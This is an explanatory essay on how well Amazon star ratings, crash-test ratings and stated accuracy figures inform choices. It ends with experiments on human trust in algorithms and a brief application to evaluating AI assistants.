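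Resale prices offer a check that doesn't depend on Consumer Reports, because products that work well and last should keep more of their value. Amazon ratings did not predict resale prices either. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) later repeated the comparison with Consumer Reports and also found a poor correlation.

### Too few ratings, and the pull of price and brand

De Langhe and colleagues found that many averages came from too few ratings to be informative. Suppose individual ratings of a product have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, and the true averages of competing products have a standard deviation of 0.3. The best estimate of a product's true average is then the mean of its actual ratings and 16 imaginary ratings at the category average. The actual ratings make up 20% of that estimate if the product has four of them, and about 86% if it has 100.

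But small samples can't explain the whole result. Under the same assumptions, if users judged exactly what the laboratory measures, the higher-rated product would also have the higher laboratory score 65% of the time with four ratings each and 75% of the time with 16. The products in the study had 271 ratings on average, though popular products account for many of those. The link with test scores was stronger for products with many ratings, but according to Low's report, it was not particularly good even when those ratings were very similar. Users must therefore have been rating something other than tested performance.

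Price and brand accounted for part of the gap between Amazon ratings and test scores. Among products with the same Consumer Reports score, expensive ones and premium brands had higher ratings, and brand image explained more of the variation in ratings than tested quality did. The Fiscal Times notes that price also predicted the test scores better than the ratings did.

Later experiments suggest that price has the opposite effect on ratings. *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025) describes six studies by Zeng and co-authors, using products such as power banks and projectors, in which people rated higher-priced products more harshly because they expected more for their money. People reading the ratings tended not to allow for this and underestimated the quality of the expensive products.

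The two results are compatible if paying more makes buyers stricter but expensive products on Amazon have other advantages that outweigh the strictness. These products may look better, feel sturdier or carry a name the buyer likes. Some of these are real benefits that Consumer Reports doesn't score, so the Amazon data don't prove that high prices fooled reviewers. But the data show that shoppers who read the stars as a measure of performance will be misled towards premium brands.

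### How much shoppers think the stars show

De Langhe and colleagues asked people to look up pairs of products on Amazon and judge which one Consumer Reports would score higher. A follow-up study instead asked which product was of better quality. In both studies, people relied heavily on the average rating, more than on price or the number of ratings. They trusted an average from a handful of ratings about as much as one from a large sample. De Langhe and colleagues call this an "illusion of validity".

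In the Amazon data, expensive products got more stars than cheap ones of the same tested quality. An earlier version of *Navigating by the Stars* reported that shoppers expect ratings to reflect value for money, or quality minus price. If ratings did reflect value, an expensive product would need to be better than a cheap one to earn the same stars.

Shoppers notice the number of ratings but misread it. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Powell and colleagues in which 132 adults chose between pairs of phone cases. They routinely picked the case with more reviews, often even when both had low ratings. Stanford News' *Online consumers choose inferior products despite evidence of their poor quality* reports that participants took a large number of reviews as a sign of quality, when it shows only how precise the average is. The researchers also found no relationship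 between a product's number of reviews and its rating across 15 million Amazon reviews.

When both ratings are low, this habit leads to the worse choice. If two phone cases are both rated 3.5 in a category that averages 4.2, the spreads assumed above give a best estimate of 4.1 for a case with four ratings and 3.6 for a case with 100. The low score from four ratings could easily be bad luck. When ratings are high, the number of reviews should count in a product's favour. A 4.5 from 100 people is better evidence than a 4.7 from four, because the best estimate is 4.5 for the first and 4.3 for the second.

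### Who writes reviews

Even a large sample can mislead if the people in it are unusual. The Conversation cites data from one large retailer where 1.5% of buyers left a review. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2009) gave two reasons why reviewers are unrepresentative. People mostly buy products they expect to like, so many who would have disliked a product never rate it. Among buyers, the delighted and the angry are more likely to write reviews than the satisfied. As a result, products get many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings and little in between. Scientific American's *Manipulation of the Crowd* describes a controlled offline survey about some of these seemingly divisive products, in which most people gave them three or four stars and almost nobody gave one or five.

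Retailers that email buyers to ask for a review get reviews from some people who would otherwise not write one. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, analysed 238,809 reviews from four online retailers. Buyers who responded to an email gave 4.3 stars on average, while people who came to the site on their own gave 3.88. Almost none of the second group had a "verified buyer" label, so some of them may not have bought the product there.

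A gap of 0.4 stars is large enough to reverse many comparisons if one seller sends emails and its competitor doesn't.

### Earlier ratings and paid ones

People who review on a website can usually see what others have written. In Askalidis and Malthouse's data, ratings from self-motivated visitors fell by about 0.0125 stars with each successive review, or about a quarter of a star by the twentieth. Ratings from emailed buyers, who were not shown the existing ratings, stayed level. The decline may have occurred because visible ratings influenced later reviewers, or because different kinds of people reviewed later.

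Only an experiment can separate these explanations. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake positive vote as soon as they appeared. On average, these comments ended up with scores 25% higher than untouched comments. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that they were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the average was 1.9. Fake negative votes had no such lasting effect because other users tended to cancel them, according to Slashdot's *Why You Shouldn't Trust Internet Comments*. Voting on a comment takes less thought than reviewing a blood pressure monitor, so the effect may be a different size for product reviews. But the experiment shows that one early vote can change later ones when the thing being judged is the same.

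Sellers can also buy early reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited paid reviewers in private Facebook groups. Ratings rose for a short time. After the recruiting stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that sellers bought reviews mostly for poor products.

Paid reviews distort a product's average rating most when it has few honest ones. A product with 20 honest ratings averaging 3.8 needs only 15 fake five-star ratings to reach 4.3, whereas one with 1,000 honest ratings needs about 715. Nobody knows how much fake reviews contributed to the 57% figure, but unlike a general tendency among reviewers to rate generously, fake reviews help some products and not others.

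### Do laboratory scores measure quality?

The *Journal of Consumer Research* published three replies alongside the 2016 paper. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein answered all three in *Star wars* (2016).

Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters to consumers. A test score leaves out how a product looks and whether its owner enjoys it, and a short test may not show how well the product will hold up over years of use. If buyers care about these things and their ratings reflect them, a low correlation with Consumer Reports scores does not mean the ratings are flawed.

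Shoppers use the stars as more than a guide to enjoyment, which weakens this reply. More than 70% of the participants in the original research said they used ratings and reviews to judge durability, reliability, safety and performance. Dai, Chan and Mogilner (2018) found in a field study and four experiments that people rely on reviews less for experiences than for material goods, because they think opinions of experiences depend less on objective quality. Shoppers therefore seem to treat reviews of goods as evidence of quality.

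The resale data count against the claim that ratings capture durability that laboratories miss. If they did, they should predict resale prices, because second-hand buyers should pay more for products that last. Somebody who writes a review in the first week also can't know how long the product will last. Reviews are more useful for defects, as Low's report points out, because hundreds of them can show roughly how often a fault occurs, which a single test score can't. But that estimate will usually be too high, since angry buyers are more likely to write reviews.

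Taste is harder to dismiss, since laboratory tests can't predict which headphones someone will like, but an average rating may not predict this either. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) tested this in an online experiment. Participants under 30 or over 50 chose between a safe payment and one of two pop-culture quizzes that paid according to how well they did. They entered markets of 30 people one at a time and saw the ratings left by those before them.

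Ratings raised average earnings when one quiz was easier for both age groups. When the better quiz depended on age, ratings didn't change average earnings but shifted earnings towards the age group that preferred the higher-rated quiz. Which quiz was rated higher depended partly on who had arrived first. Showing people only the ratings from their own age group helped, but hiding a quiz's ratings until it had at least five didn't.

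In this experiment, 97% of participants left a rating and nobody paid for fake ones, so the problem lay in averaging the ratings of people who wanted different things. Bohren and colleagues deliberately chose quizzes on which the two groups had opposite preferences, and most products won't divide buyers so neatly. Still, given this result, Simonson's defence counts against relying on the average star rating, because if ratings mostly reflect taste, a shopper needs to know whose taste they reflect. He and Bond (2013) likewise argue that how well a rating predicts a reader's enjoyment depends on how similar the reader's preferences are to the reviewer's.

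### Can a weak signal still be useful?

Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, argued that a low correlation was unsurprising because consumers differ, ratings change over time, and the process that produces them is complicated. De Langhe and colleagues replied that this misunderstood their aim, which was to compare what ratings show with what shoppers think they show. Their reply is more convincing, because the people in their studies behaved as if the correlation were far higher than the 0.2 a marketing professor may expect.

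Winer and Fader also questioned whether the low correlation matters, arguing that shoppers use several sources of information and make better decisions when those sources are less correlated. That holds when each source carries information that the others lack. But a coin toss is also uncorrelated with Consumer Reports scores, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that Amazon ratings help shoppers.

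Suppose a shopper has a second source that identifies the better performer 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the stars. The chance that the second source is right rises to 76% when the stars agree with it and falls to 64% when they disagree. The shopper should follow the second source either way, so the stars change the shopper's confidence but not the purchase. The stars could change the purchase if the other evidence were evenly balanced, or if they reflected something that evidence didn't cover, such as whether a bike helmet is comfortable. This reasoning does not apply to a shopper who looks only at the stars.

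Kozinets objected that the paper covered only a small part of consumer experience, and de Langhe and colleagues agreed. They studied average ratings, but reviewers put most of what they know in the text. For example, a reviewer who gives a car seat two stars because it doesn't fit a small car lowers the average for everyone, but the written review tells owners of small cars what they need to know. The objection doesn't weaken the finding about average ratings, but it does limit the finding to them.

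### How far this applies to AI tools

The 57% figure doesn't transfer to AI assistants. It depends on how much the products in a category differ and how easily users notice, and both may be quite different for chatbots. The quiz experiment is more relevant, because the best assistant can also depend on who is asking, as it did for the accountant with tax questions.

Amazon's ratings also have a common scale, which most users' reports about AI lack. Except on leaderboards built from users' votes, people describe their experience in words. If one programmer calls an assistant "amazing" and another calls its rival "solid", the two judgments can't be averaged.

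A car seat stays the same after people review it, but an AI company can change its product overnight. Someone who read February 2026 reviews of Claude Code and installed it in late March got a version with a lower default effort setting than the reviewers' version. More reviews from February would only have made the description of the old version more precise.

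## Cars before and after published crash tests

Amazon shoppers who doubted the star ratings could look up a laboratory score, but until 1979, Americans buying a car had no published score for how well it would protect them in a crash. They could go by its size, the maker's reputation and advertising, and what had happened to people they knew. Consumer magazines tested qualities such as braking and handling, which help a driver avoid a crash but not survive one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety, crashed cars into a barrier at 30 mph, but only to check that they met the legal minimum, so a pass did not show which of two passing cars was safer.

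Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA in the late 1970s, recalls in *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless* that the agency received about 200,000 letters a year asking for safety information. Car companies still believed that safety didn't sell. A Ford vice president told Jack Gillis, a NHTSA employee, that buyers claimed to care about safety but ignored it in the showroom. Gillis ran focus groups and found that buyers assumed the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe. People won't pay for a difference they can't see, so their behaviour in the showroom was poor evidence that they didn't care about safety.

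A 1996 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government, explains why companies had little reason to publish crash tests. Each test cost about $15,000 plus the price of the car, and whoever paid for it could not stop others from using the results for free. Manufacturers ran their own tests but kept the results secret, and buyers might not have believed a company that rated its own cars.

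### Why drivers can't learn this from experience

By the review's figures, an average American driver in the mid-1990s had a crash of any kind about once in 16 years of driving, and a fatal one about once in 4,300 years. Over 50 years of driving, that comes to about three crashes and a 1% chance of a fatal one. Almost every car therefore seems safe to its owner. Someone who survives a bad crash may credit the car, but can't know how a different car would have performed. People who died in less safe cars can't report their experience.

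Pooling drivers' experiences helps only on a very large scale. If one car model has a 20% lower risk of death than another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 280 fatal crashes in the safer model and 350 in the other. It would take about 1.5 million years of driving in each model to produce that many crashes, assuming the same kinds of people drive both.

A car model's death rate usually doesn't show how safe its design is. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, lists death rates for cars from model years 1985 to 1987. They ranged from 60 deaths a year per million registered cars for the Volvo 740 and 760 to 520 for the Chevrolet Corvette, mainly because of who drove them and how. Relative to the rate predicted from the driver's age and sex and the size of the car, the Chevrolet Nova's death rate was still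 about a third higher than the four-door Toyota Corolla's. The two were essentially the same car, but someone comparing their records would have concluded that the Toyota was safer.

### How the ratings began

In 1972, Congress passed a law directing NHTSA to give buyers comparative information on crash protection, and six years later the agency set up the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). Claybrook described the program's origins in a 2019 speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety organisation. NHTSA had just issued an air bag rule after ten years of controversy, and raising the legal test speed as well was politically impossible. Claybrook was also shocked when the president of General Motors told her the company checked its cars at only 31 mph. Two NHTSA engineers suggested crashing cars at 35 mph and publishing the results. A crash at 35 mph involves 36% more energy than one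 at the legal test speed of 30 mph, so it can reveal differences between cars that all pass the legal test.

Small Japanese cars were selling fast because they used little fuel, but they did much worse in the crash tests than small American ones. Claybrook warned the Japanese manufacturers over lunch at a conference in Paris in 1978. When NHTSA announced the results in early 1979, the companies had statements ready about how they were upgrading their cars.

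Gillis then turned the results into *The Car Book*, a free 68-page booklet that listed them by make and model. Most of the cars in it had failed the tests at 35 mph. Claybrook offered it on a national television show, and 450,000 viewers asked for a copy. The Reagan administration stopped publishing the booklet but kept the tests, and Gillis left the agency to publish it privately.

For years, NHTSA published its crash test results as raw measurements of the forces on a dummy's head, chest and legs. It introduced stars with the 1994 models, based on the head and chest measurements. One star meant at least a 45% chance of serious injury in a crash like the test, and five stars meant 10% or less. Buyers saw the stars but not the percentages. Critics objected that people associate stars with good performance, so a car with a 45% chance of seriously injuring its driver shouldn't get one.

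### One star for the Rover 100

Europe got a similar programme, Euro NCAP, in 1997. It published its first results on 4 February and based its frontal test on a crash in which two cars meet at 40 mph with 40% of their fronts overlapping, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* lists the ratings of the first seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three stars out of four, four other models earned two, and the popular Rover 100 earned one. The front of the Rover's interior caved in, and the dummy's head missed the air bag and hit the pillar beside the windscreen.

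Manufacturers attacked the tests and claimed that no car could ever earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 did five months later. Euro NCAP (1997) lists it as the only one of 13 family cars to get that rating. (What Car? names the V40 instead and describes a five-star scale, but the fifth star was added later.) Five months is too short to design a new car, so the Volvo probably wasn't a response to the first ratings.

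The Independent's *The high road to disaster* reported that two expensive cars in the same round, the £20,000 Mercedes C-class and the £17,000 BMW 3 Series, earned two stars each, fewer than the Ford Mondeo or Vauxhall Vectra. Buyers would have been right to trust Volvo's reputation for safety, but not to take a prestigious badge as a sign of crash protection.

Renault is a clearer case of a company responding to its score. Its Laguna had earned three stars in that round. Evo reports that the company was disappointed and made safety a priority in later models. Euro NCAP added a fifth star once many cars were earning four. The European Commission records that the second-generation Laguna became the first car to earn five, in June 2001. What Car? credits the five-star result to side curtain air bags and seat belts that limit the load on the chest.

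### Whether good scores predicted survival

A car that protects a dummy in a laboratory may not protect a person on the road. To find out whether it does, Kahane studied head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers wore seat belts and at least one of them died. This comparison removed the effect of driving habits, because once two cars have collided, who survives depends mainly on the cars' crash protection and weight, and on the drivers' age and sex.

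Kahane found 396 such collisions in which NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents, and calculated how many driver deaths to expect from the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes. In 125 of these collisions, the dummy's chest deceleration in the test had exceeded 56 g (56 times the acceleration of gravity) for one car but not the other. Eighty drivers died in the cars with the worse score, 17% more than the 68.2 expected, and 74 died in the cars with the better score, 5% fewer than the 77.6 expected. After adjusting for weight, age and sex, the driver of the better-scoring car had a 19% lower risk of death.

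Kahane chose the 56 g cutoff because it gave the largest difference in a sample of about that size, and choosing a cutoff this way tends to exaggerate the effect. But a cutoff of 60 g, the legal limit in the slower test, still gave a reduction of 24% in 92 collisions. Other ways of dividing the cars gave reductions of 14% to 26%. Overall, Kahane estimated that good scores meant about a 15% to 25% lower risk of death in a head-on collision with a car of equal weight.

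The scores were much less useful for choosing among good cars. Kahane found no significant difference in risk between cars with exceptional scores and cars with average ones. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported a similar result in *Highway Safety* (1995). The fifth of cars with the worst scores had significantly higher death rates in frontal crashes than the rest, but the other four-fifths did not differ significantly from one another.

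One reason is that NHTSA normally crashed only one car of each model. When it crashed 12 Chevrolet Citations built one after another, their head injury scores ranged from 495 to 954. The legal limit was 1,000. GAO also compared NHTSA's tests with manufacturers' own tests of the same models. The two tests would have produced ratings one star apart in 32% of cases and two or more stars apart in 8%. A one-star difference between two cars could therefore easily be due to chance.

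The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, began publishing results of a different frontal test in 1995. Only the driver's side of the car's front hits the barrier, at 40 mph, so less of the car's structure absorbs the energy. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005) compared ratings from this test with deaths on the road. In head-on crashes between a vehicle rated good and one rated poor, the driver of the good-rated vehicle had 74% lower odds of dying, with a confidence interval of 28% to 91%. In a broader comparison of two-vehicle crashes, the estimated reduction was 34% and not statistically significant.

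IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004) presents the larger figure as meaning that drivers were about 74% less likely to die. This treats odds as probabilities and overstates the effect. For example, if 70% of the drivers in poor-rated vehicles died, 74% lower odds would mean that 38% of the drivers in good-rated vehicles died, a reduction of just under half.

That would still be a larger effect than Kahane found. The two studies covered different cars and the IIHS estimate is imprecise, but the IIHS test also resembles more real crashes than NHTSA's does. The National Academies review found that only 1% of vehicles in frontal crashes that injured or killed someone had hit something as squarely as cars do in NHTSA's test, while 21% were in crashes where the fronts only partly overlapped.

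### Did publishing the results make cars safer?

Cars did better in the tests. GAO calculated that the average chance of serious injury in NHTSA's 35 mph test fell from 51% for 1980 models to 19% for 1993 models. But 1980 was the worst year on record, and NHTSA reported a smaller improvement, of about a third. Kahane compared the trend with deaths on the road, again using head-on collisions between belted drivers.

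| Model years | Risk of death in head-on collisions (average = 100) | Share of cars with a poor overall test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–82 | 119 | 49% |
| 1983–86 | 95 | 14% |
| 1987–91 | 91 | 9% |

The risk fell by 24% overall. Better roads, less drunk driving and wider use of seat belts can't explain this, because the comparison uses belted drivers in the same crash. New laws are harder to rule out as a cause. In 1984, the government ordered manufacturers to phase in air bags or automatic seat belts, starting with the 1987 models. Air bags greatly improved the later scores. GAO found that from 1987 on, the average head injury risk was 6% in cars with air bags and 22% in cars without them.

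But most of the improvement on the road had come by 1986, before the law took effect, and NHTSA tested no car with an air bag until the 1987 models. Manufacturers also went beyond the law, which limited the forces on the dummies only at 30 mph. Fewer than 25% of the 1979 models met those limits at 35 mph, but more than 60% of the 1986–91 models did. Industry representatives told GAO that they tried to design cars to meet the limits in the 35 mph test. This is good evidence that the published tests changed designs. Laws seem to have mattered too, because light trucks and vans came under the safety standards later than cars and their scores lagged behind.

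Neither Kahane nor GAO claims to know how much of the improvement the programme caused. Manufacturers might have improved their cars anyway as they adopted newer designs and computer simulation, and there was no comparable market without published tests. The AA, a British motoring organisation that helped found Euro NCAP, has repeated an estimate that the European programme had helped save more than 78,000 lives by 2017. That estimate has the same problem. The European Union was introducing a similar frontal test as a legal requirement, at a slightly lower speed, so some of those lives would probably have been saved without the star ratings.

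### Buyers who never saw the scores

Published crash tests can save lives by leading buyers to choose safer cars or manufacturers to build them. There is less evidence that buyers changed their choices. When NHTSA held focus groups in 1993, 14 years after the first NCAP results, almost no participants had heard of the program. NHTSA's hotline received about 35,000 requests for crash test data in 1994, when Americans were buying about 15 million new vehicles a year. *Consumer Reports* and *The Car Book* reached far more people with the same results, but it is unknown how many readers acted on them.

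According to the National Academies review, people tended to choose a type of car first, based on price, size and intended use, and then compare models. In group interviews in 1985, car buyers said they would use crash results when comparing models, to rule out the worst performers. This would have been a sensible use of the scores, given what Kahane and GAO later found.

Many buyers instead judged safety by equipment, asking whether a car had air bags or antilock brakes but not how well the whole car performed. Air bags were a good sign, but antilock brakes had not reduced the number or cost of crashes, perhaps partly because some drivers continued to pump them. In General Motors' surveys, safety rose from 25th among buyers' reasons for choosing a car in 1987 to sixth in 1994. Air bags became common in the same years, so the crash ratings may have had little to do with the rise.

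The Rover 100 is the best-known case of buyers rejecting a car because of a bad crash-test score. What Car? writes that Rover withdrew it soon after the test because the result put off so many people, but gives no sales figures. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019), by Gillis, also credits consumer demand with changing manufacturers' attitudes. Gillis spent decades publishing the ratings and had an interest in their success.

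The Japanese companies began upgrading their cars after a private warning, before buyers had seen any results. Fear of bad publicity was apparently enough to make them act without first losing sales. The improvements protected everyone who bought the cars, including people who had never heard of the tests. By Kahane's figures, about half of the 1979–82 models had poor scores, compared with 9% of the 1987–91 models.

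### Bigger cars and smaller stars

Hitting NHTSA's rigid barrier is roughly like colliding with another car of the same weight. The ratings therefore can't show how a small car would fare against a large one, and weight matters far more than the differences they do show. The National Academies review cites an analysis of more than 40,000 driver deaths. The driver of the lighter car was about four times as likely to die when the other car weighed 50% more, and 12 times as likely when it weighed twice as much. A good score reduced the risk by only 15% to 25%.

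*Using Safety Labels to Make Cars Safer*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that when a very small car with five stars collides with a large car with fewer stars, the people in the small car may fare much worse. NHTSA grouped cars by weight class and warned buyers not to compare stars across classes, but several consumer guides listed the cars alphabetically or by manufacturer.

Ordinary impressions reflected the protective effect of size and weight better than the official rating did. When Volvo asked 300 recent car buyers in Sweden in 1993 what makes a car safe, nearly two-thirds named qualities such as being large, heavy or robust. An American who ignored the star ratings and bought a bigger car could have been better protected than one who compared stars across vehicle classes.

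The belief that bigger is safer is also only partly true. A heavier car protects its own occupants partly by putting people in the other car at greater risk. Pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs) were more than twice as likely as cars to be in rollover crashes that killed or injured someone. Rollovers accounted for a third of occupant deaths in the early 1990s, but NHTSA did not rate vehicles for rollover risk until Congress required it to in 2000.

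### When most cars get five stars

By the 2020 model year, the American ratings barely distinguished one car from another, a problem Gillis calls "starflation". Of 353 vehicles that NHTSA tested, 73% earned five stars and the rest earned four, except the Ford Transit van. Two of these vehicles picked at random would have the same rating about 60% of the time.

The high scores are partly a sign of success, since manufacturers had learned to do well in the tests. But NHTSA had added no new tests for a decade, and Claybrook argues that real differences remained and that the standard was too low to reveal them. In *The Car Book*, Gillis uses the same crash data to rate cars on a finer scale, from 1 to 10. The 12 Citations are a reason for caution, though. If the differences between cars are smaller than the variation between two crashes of the same model, a finer scale mostly ranks cars by chance.

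A harder or broader test is a better remedy. After adding its fifth star, Euro NCAP added tests covering rear seats, child seats, pedestrians and cyclists. About 7% of the cars sold in Europe had three stars or fewer, although that figure counts sales and the American one counts models. Harder tests can make ratings confusing for buyers, because five stars may not mean the same thing from one year to another. A similar programme for AI tools would need to renew its tests even more often.

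### Protection on the tested side

IIHS later introduced a small overlap test, in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles after the test began, and almost three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

IIHS then ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating for the driver's side. In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating on both sides. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* lists three of the others as acceptable, two as marginal and the Toyota RAV4 as poor.

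Drivers were better protected, and the manufacturers had not cheated. IIHS had chosen to test the driver's side because every car on the road has a driver but not always a front passenger. *IIHS Reports Poorer Protection for Passengers in Small Overlap Test* (2016) quotes a statement in which the Institute said it had encouraged companies to fix that side first if this let them improve more vehicles quickly. But a passenger who saw a good rating had no reason to suspect that it applied only to the driver.

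The Institute responded by rating the passenger's side too, and required a good or acceptable result there for its top award for 2018. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group it rated earned a good rating, according to AutoConnectedCar's *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. The SUVs were a different class of vehicle, so comparing the two groups can't show how much any model improved. None of the cars had the structural weakness found in some of the SUVs, but in five the air bags did not reliably protect the passenger's head.

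## What people do when they are given accuracy figures

Few American car buyers in the early 1990s had heard of the government's crash ratings, so we can learn little from their choices about how people respond to a test result they have read. In experiments, researchers can tell every participant how accurate a tool is, let them use it, and count how often they follow its advice. The tool is usually a simple predictor that answers one kind of question. Its stated accuracy is the share of answers it got right in an earlier test, and its observed accuracy is the share that users see it get right.

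### A test result against twenty observations

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked online workers to predict whether someone at a speed dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants read about the two people and made a prediction, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large data set, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The researchers had built four models with those accuracies that agreed on all 40 cases in the experiment, so they could give true figures while showing every participant the same predictions. After 20 cases, a screen showed participants their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

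Before that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than the rest. Those who had read 60% or 70% switched about as often as those given no figure. The stated figure still mattered after the screen, but less. The share of variation in switching that it explained fell from 6.1% to 1.4%, which implies that the gaps between the groups had shrunk by about half.

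The researchers had tested each model on 500 daters, and 20 more cases are weak evidence beside a test that large. Adding 16 right answers out of 20 to 450 out of 500 lowers the estimated accuracy from 90% to 89.6%, and adding them to 300 out of 500 raises it from 60% to 60.8%. If the 20 cases were typical of the test, the stated figure should have mattered almost as much after participants saw them as before. But participants didn't know how large the test was, and those who had read 60% had some reason to doubt that the figure applied. A 60% model scores 80% or better on 20 cases only about 5% of the time. Yin and colleagues point out that relying on one's own observations is sensible when a test differs from real use, but that a few unlucky cases can also turn people against an accurate model.

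A second experiment, with 757 participants, varied the model's score on the first 20 cases. When the model got all 20 right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate continued to follow it more than people who had read that it was 60% accurate. When it got only 11 right, the stated figure no longer made a detectable difference. This was sensible, because a model that is right 90% of the time would do that badly in only about one in 17,000 sets of 20 cases. In a third experiment, with 1,042 participants, people relied more on models with higher observed accuracy, whichever figure they had read. The stated figures were further apart in this experiment, 50% and 90%, and they still had some effect after a score of 55%.

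In a yes-or-no task, the decision to follow a model should depend mainly on whether it is more accurate than its user. Suppose a user is right 65% of the time, and the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. When the two disagree, a 90% accurate model is right 83% of the time, and a 60% accurate model is right 45% of the time. The user should normally follow the first model and overrule the second. Participants in Yin and colleagues' study seem to have roughly compared the model's accuracy with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 did at least as well as the model on the first 20 cases. After seeing both scores, people in every group agreed with the model more often, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%.

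### When people see an algorithm make mistakes

Seeing an algorithm perform can also make people less willing to use it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether their rewards would depend on the algorithm's future predictions or the human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

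One failure can rationally lower trust by more than one success raises it, but that doesn't justify preferring a forecaster with a worse record. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar result from a 1986 study by Arkes and co-authors, who asked people to judge from three grades whether a student had earned honours. They gave participants a simple rule that was right 70% of the time and warned some of them that people who tried to beat it did much worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than it would have. Those who received feedback during the task departed from it more, perhaps because each mistake encouraged them to look for a better rule.

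*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 800 and 711 participants. People estimated the chance that a couple would want a second date, then saw an AI's estimate and could move theirs towards it. Some learned after each couple what had happened. Learning the outcomes increased the weight they gave the AI's estimates by about 0.3 standard deviations, more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Their final estimates became only modestly more accurate.

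The conflict may arise because the experiments gave people different amounts of control. Ahn's and Yin's participants made their own prediction first and decided case by case whether to change it. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had to commit to one forecaster's future predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter can edit or discard the draft, so everyday use is closer to Ahn's experiments. Choosing which assistant to pay for is closer to the all-or-nothing choice in *Algorithm Aversion*, and one memorable error may reduce trust more there.

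A more recent experiment used records of predictions by ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed people 24 records, each listing eight successes and failures, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some participants believed the records came from an AI predicting share prices, some from a human doing the same, and some from dice. All three groups saw the same patterns of successes and failures. The analysis covered 810 people.

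People judged an AI's record much as they judged a person's. They were 56 percentage points more likely to rely on the AI when its record was mostly successful than when it was mostly unsuccessful. The difference was 61 points for humans and 30 for dice. A simple test did not detect a difference between the AI and human figures, but a more detailed statistical model found a small one. Whether the successes came early or late made almost no difference for AI or humans. With dice, people tended to expect recent luck to reverse.

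Participants then learned how many of their own calls had been right and chose whether an AI or a human would supply one last record. About 82% of those who had seen only dice chose the AI, as did 82% of those who had seen human records, but only 57% of those who had seen AI records. Half of the 24 records were successes, so the last group had seen an AI that was right half the time. That put some of them off AI, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but most still preferred it to a human.

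This choice also depended on how many of their own calls participants had got right. Among people who had judged AI records, 65% stayed with AI after a good score and 47% after a bad one. Among those who had judged human records, 25% stayed with humans after a good score and 12% after a bad one. The two drops did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that people blamed the AI more than they blamed the humans.

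### Comparing a tool's accuracy with one's own

A tool that is right 70% of the time can improve its user's answers to questions they find hard and worsen their answers to easy ones. Liang and colleagues tested whether people notice this. University students judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and could ask an algorithm for advice. The researchers told them the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays. On their own, students were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and 53% on hard ones.

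The best strategy was to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and follow it on hard ones. If half the displays were easy and half hard, a student who did this would get about 82.5% right, compared with 74% by working alone and 70% by always following the algorithm. The 162 students in the second experiment asked for advice on 30% to 40% of hard displays and only 8% of easy ones. They scored about 78% overall, roughly halfway between working alone and the best strategy.

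It is less clear that seeing their own scores made the students selective. On average, students who saw a summary of their scores after every 80 displays asked for advice about as often as those who did not. The type of practice made more difference. Students who had practised on hard displays, and had seen how badly they did, later asked for advice on 40% of hard displays, compared with 30% for students who had practised only on easy ones.

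In a third experiment, 65 students regularly saw the algorithm's score along with their own. The researchers told half of them to use the algorithm for the hard displays. Those students asked for advice on 56% of hard displays and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students in the earlier experiment had held back because they wanted to get better at the task themselves. Students also asked for some advice on easy displays, where they already knew the answer, possibly to check whether the algorithm was as accurate as the researchers claimed.

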